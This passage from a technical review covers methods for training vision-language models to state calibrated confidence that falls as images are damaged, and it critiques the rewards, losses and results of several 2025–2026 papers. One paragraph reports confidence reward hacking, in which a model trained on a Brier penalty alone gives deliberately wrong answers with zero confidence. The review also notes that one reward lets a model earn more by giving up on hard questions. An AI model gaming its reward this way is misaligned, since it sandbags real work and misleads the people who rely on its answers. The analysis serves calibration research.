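In most tests on damaged images, the assistants' confidence did not fall with their accuracy. Correcting an assistant after training, for example by combining its token probability with its stated confidence, can't fix this if neither measure changes when the image is damaged. Several groups have therefore tried to train assistants to lower their confidence as the visual evidence weakens.

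### When honesty earns the highest reward

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, it is the same whatever confidence the model states. In *SAVOR*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3-8B with a correctness-only reward, and its ECE on questions about whether an object is in a picture rose from 17.5 to 27.2 points.

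The Brier score can supply the missing incentive. Let $a$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = a - (c-a)^2.$$

If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $c = p$, so stating the true probability gives the highest average score. The remaining $p^2$ grows with $p$, so being right more often also raises the score. At $p = 0.7$, a model that states 70% confidence scores 0.49 on average, and one that states 95% scores 0.43.

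Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in text-only models and call it confidence reward hacking (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*). A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the Brier penalty alone got fewer than 0.1% of questions right on all four collections. Adding the correctness reward kept accuracy within about 2 points of that achieved by training for correctness only.

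The balance between the two parts of the reward also matters. Doubling the penalty makes the honest model's expected reward $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half, so the model earns more reward by giving up on hard questions. On the hardest questions in one collection, accuracy fell from 21.0% to 9.6%.

Tan and colleagues also derive a general test for rewards. Suppose an answer given with confidence $c$ is rewarded $f(c)$ if right and $g(c)$ if wrong. Expected reward is highest only when $c$ equals the probability of being right, provided that $f'(c)/(c-1)$ and $g'(c)/c$ are equal and negative at every $c$. For the combined reward above, both equal −2. Passing the test makes calibrated confidence optimal on the training images, but doesn't guarantee calibration on other images.

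### Brier rewards for image questions

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, split the confidence in two. The model describes the image and states a visual confidence $v$, then reasons and states a reasoning confidence $r$. Its overall confidence is the harmonic mean $\Phi = 2vr/(v+r)$, and the reward is

$$R = \lambda_1 a - \lambda_2(\Phi-a)^2 - \lambda_3(v-s)^2.$$

The target $s$ estimates how strongly the description is based on the image. It is high when masking 80% of the image would greatly change the model's word probabilities, and when the model is sure of each word.

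If their weights are equal, the first two terms reward a $\Phi$ that matches the true probability that the answer is right, but adding the third can make the reward favour a different value. The method scales $s$ relative to the other answers in the batch, so $s$ averages about 0.5 however clear the pictures are. With $v = 0.5$, $\Phi$ can't exceed 0.67, even if the model is right 95% of the time.

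The method still worked well on average. Over 13 benchmarks, it lowered the ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B from 42.1 to 9.8 points and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 72.7%. With the simpler Brier reward, ECE was 16.7 points and accuracy was 70.4%. But calibration carried over unevenly, with an ECE of 2.6 points on the collection that supplied the training questions and 33.5 on MMMU-Pro.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from a set of mathematical problems. Average confidence fell from 83% to 22% after their training, from 94% to 53% with the simpler Brier reward, and from 93% to 70% without training. The training had not included stating confidence without an image, so this tested a new condition. But the comparison doesn't include accuracy without the images, so it can't show whether 22% is the right level. Removing an image is also a much larger change than blurring it.

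SAVOR adds a bonus to the Brier penalty for improving calibration across the eight answers to a question:

$$R_{\text{cal}} = -(c-a)^2 + 0.5\,(\text{ECE}_{\text{previous}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{group}}).$$

With a separate reward for correctness, the Brier part favours honest statements of confidence. The bonus should have no effect, because it is the same for all eight answers and the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Yet Ding and colleagues report that removing the bonus raised ECE from 8.5 to 13.9 points. Either their code differs from the published formula or something else caused the increase.

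The whole calibration reward has a clearer effect. Without it, ECE was 26.8 points and accuracy was about the same. SAVOR raised AUROC to 0.86, from 0.59 with training for correctness only, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. These tests used undamaged images, so they don't show whether confidence falls when image quality gets worse.

### Pairing degrees of noise with target confidences

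A more direct approach is to show the model damaged pictures and tell it how confident to be. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, build the training examples as follows:

1. Take a question and answer about a picture, and have a small language model name the key object.
2. Locate the object and trace its outline with two existing vision models.
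3. Draw a target confidence $c$ between 0 and 100%.
4. Add Gaussian noise to the object only, in $T_{\max}(1-c/100)$ steps, so that 100% means no noise and 0% means the most.
5. Ask how certain one should be of "the model's answer", with $c$ as the correct reply. The third-person wording is there because models rated their own answers too highly.

Training has two stages. The first minimises the cross-entropy $-\log P(c \mid \text{image}, \text{question})$. The second teaches the model to prefer $c$ to the opposite value, $100-c$:

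$$-\log\sigma\Bigl(\tfrac{\beta}{|c|}\log P(c) - \tfrac{\beta}{|100-c|}\log P(100-c) - m\Bigr),$$

where the vertical bars give the length of each reply in tokens, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $m$ is a margin.

Neither loss depends on whether the answer is right. The model can minimise the first by recognising the amount of noise and stating a confidence that falls in a straight line from 100% on clear pictures to 0% at full noise. This matches the true probability of being right only if accuracy falls along the same line. There is little reason to expect that, because models make mistakes on clear pictures too, and when noise hides a steak, the plate and the wording of the question may still let the model identify it. The second loss adds little, since preferring 60% to 40% doesn't discourage 90%. A better target would be the model's measured accuracy at each noise level.

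The table shows results for the four models on POPE's hardest questions about whether an object is present, on AMBER's questions about attributes, and on MME, a general benchmark.

| Model | ECE, objects, before → after (points) | ECE, attributes | MME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 54.8 → 44.1 | 47.3 → 41.6 | 80.4 → 81.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 47.7 → 39.5 | 46.9 → 39.5 | 86.0 → 87.9 |
| InternVL2 | 18.5 → 12.9 | 25.0 → 22.5 | 84.5 → 86.1 |
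| Phi-3.5-Vision | 37.9 → 24.0 | 39.5 → 28.8 | 78.4 → 78.2 |

Calibration improved for every model with almost no loss of accuracy, but both Qwen models remained badly calibrated. Qwen2-VL's calibration scores from before this training are also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues count the answer with the highest stated confidence as the model's choice, and by this rule Qwen2-VL was initially right on only 4% of the yes-or-no object questions. A model that gives "yes" and "no" the same confidence would score this badly if ties count as errors.

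In a separate comparison, adding noise to the whole image didn't improve calibration, so placing it on the object matters. These benchmarks all use images without the training noise or any other damage, so the study doesn't test its central idea that confidence should follow visibility.

### Rewarding a gap between clean and noisy images

Du, Wang and colleagues, who also ran the medical test with the three-step interrogation described earlier, do measure sensitivity to image damage in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026). When they gradually added noise to the part of the picture that a question depends on, accuracy fell sharply while the model's average confidence hardly moved.

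The paper computes its confidence score $C$ from token probabilities. At each token, it averages $-\log$ of the probabilities of the $k$ most likely candidates, then averages the results over the answer. When $k$ is above 1, a higher score means more certainty under this formula, although the paper describes a lower score as more certain. With two candidates, for example, probabilities of 50% and 50% give 0.69, while 99% and 1% give 2.31. The reward also treats a higher score as more certain.

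Training uses 1,936 questions, each with an original image and a noisy copy. On top of rewards for correctness and format, the model gets

$$R_{\text{conf}} = \alpha\tanh\bigl(\beta(C-C')\bigr) + (2a-1)\,\bar{C},$$

where $C'$ is the score on the noisy copy and $\bar{C}$ is the normalised score on the original.

This reward fails the test for honesty because the expected value of its second term, $(2p-1)\bar{C}$, is highest at full confidence whenever $p$ is above one half and at zero confidence whenever it is below. With $p = 0.7$, that value is 0.28 at 70% confidence and 0.40 at 100%. The first term rewards a wide confidence gap even if the noise did not affect accuracy. The update also excludes answers to the noisy images, so the direct way to widen the gap is to become more confident on the originals.

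The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Math-Vision, a set of mathematical problems with images. Only noise appeared in training.

| Image | Change in $C$, before training | Change in $C$, after | ECE, before (points) | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 | 66.2 | 63.8 |
| Partly covered | −0.24 | −1.13 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Changed viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 | 65.0 | 64.2 |
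| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 | 65.4 | 63.1 |

The trained model's confidence score fell under all four kinds of damage, including the three it had not trained on. This is the best evidence among these methods that sensitivity to damage can carry over to new kinds. But the model remained extremely miscalibrated. On the original images, accuracy rose from 23.0% to 26.4%. That gain was larger than the drop in ECE, so average confidence on these images may not have fallen. Accuracy on open-ended questions dropped from 24.2% to 18.5%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose.

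At test time, Du and colleagues choose among eight answers by a vote in which each answer counts in proportion to its confidence score. Three more votes come from Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the candidates, the model's new answer after reading Gemini's critique, and an answer produced by contrasting the word probabilities for the original input and a noisy copy. With this voting, accuracy on Math-Vision was 38.0% without the confidence training and 42.4% with it. The training also improves single answers by 3.4 points, so the 4.4-point gain may not come from better confidence.

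Much of the voting system's benefit comes from using Gemini as the helper. On a smaller version of the test, the full system scored 43.8% with Gemini and 32.6% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while ordinary majority voting scored 27.7%.

### Ranking confidences

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* avoids numerical targets and compares confidences with each other. For a right answer $i$ and a wrong answer $j$ to the same question, the ranking loss is

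$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.05-(c_i-c_j)\bigr),$$

so the right answer should have at least 5 points more confidence. A second loss compares an answer to the clean image with an answer to a copy damaged at severity $s$:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; c^{(s)}-c^{(0)}+m+\alpha s\bigr).$$

This loss is zero only if confidence falls by at least $m+\alpha s$. The total reward is the sum of the rewards for correctness and format and the terms derived from these two losses, which have weights of 0.2 and 0.3.

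Neither loss steers confidence towards the true probability of being correct. Confidences of 95% and 90% satisfy the ranking loss as well as 55% and 50% do. The second loss requires confidence to fall even when the damage leaves accuracy unchanged, and so penalises a well-calibrated model in that case.

The table compares the full method with training for correctness only, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. "Severe" covers severities from 0.6 to 1.0.

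| Model | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, severe | ECE, clean (points) | ECE, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 43.7 → 55.2 | 43.6 → 53.3 | 35.4 → 30.3 | 36.4 → 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.7 → 59.0 | 50.0 → 56.8 | 31.9 → 28.7 | 34.2 → 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.0 → 64.3 | 61.8 → 62.4 | 32.3 → 27.0 | 34.0 → 29.4 |

Accuracy and calibration both improved, but the results don't show that the models learned to adjust their confidence to the image. If nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, each model's average confidence after training can be estimated as accuracy plus ECE, and it differs by less than a point between clean and severely damaged images. The damage lowered accuracy by at most 2 to 3 points, so even a well-calibrated model would have lowered its confidence only slightly.

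All eight kinds of damage in the test, including noise, fog and JPEG compression, also appeared in training. Severities above 0.6 were new, but the test can't show whether the training would help with a new kind of damage, such as blur.

Adding the second loss lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy from 65.6% with ranking alone to 63.4%, and raising that loss's weight from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered it further, to 58.9%. The ranking results need confirmation because, for both Qwen models, ranking alone raised accuracy by exactly 3.0 points and ECE by exactly 1.0 point in each of the three severity bands, which is very unlikely in separate measurements.

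A simpler alternative would be to apply the combined correctness and Brier reward to both clean and damaged images. If noise lowers the chance of being right from 70% to 40%, the confidence that maximises the expected reward also falls to 40%, but if the noise is harmless, it stays at 70%. This method would not require choosing a margin or a noise schedule. Training on some kinds of damage and testing on others would show whether the model's confidence follows the visible evidence or only responds to familiar kinds of damage.
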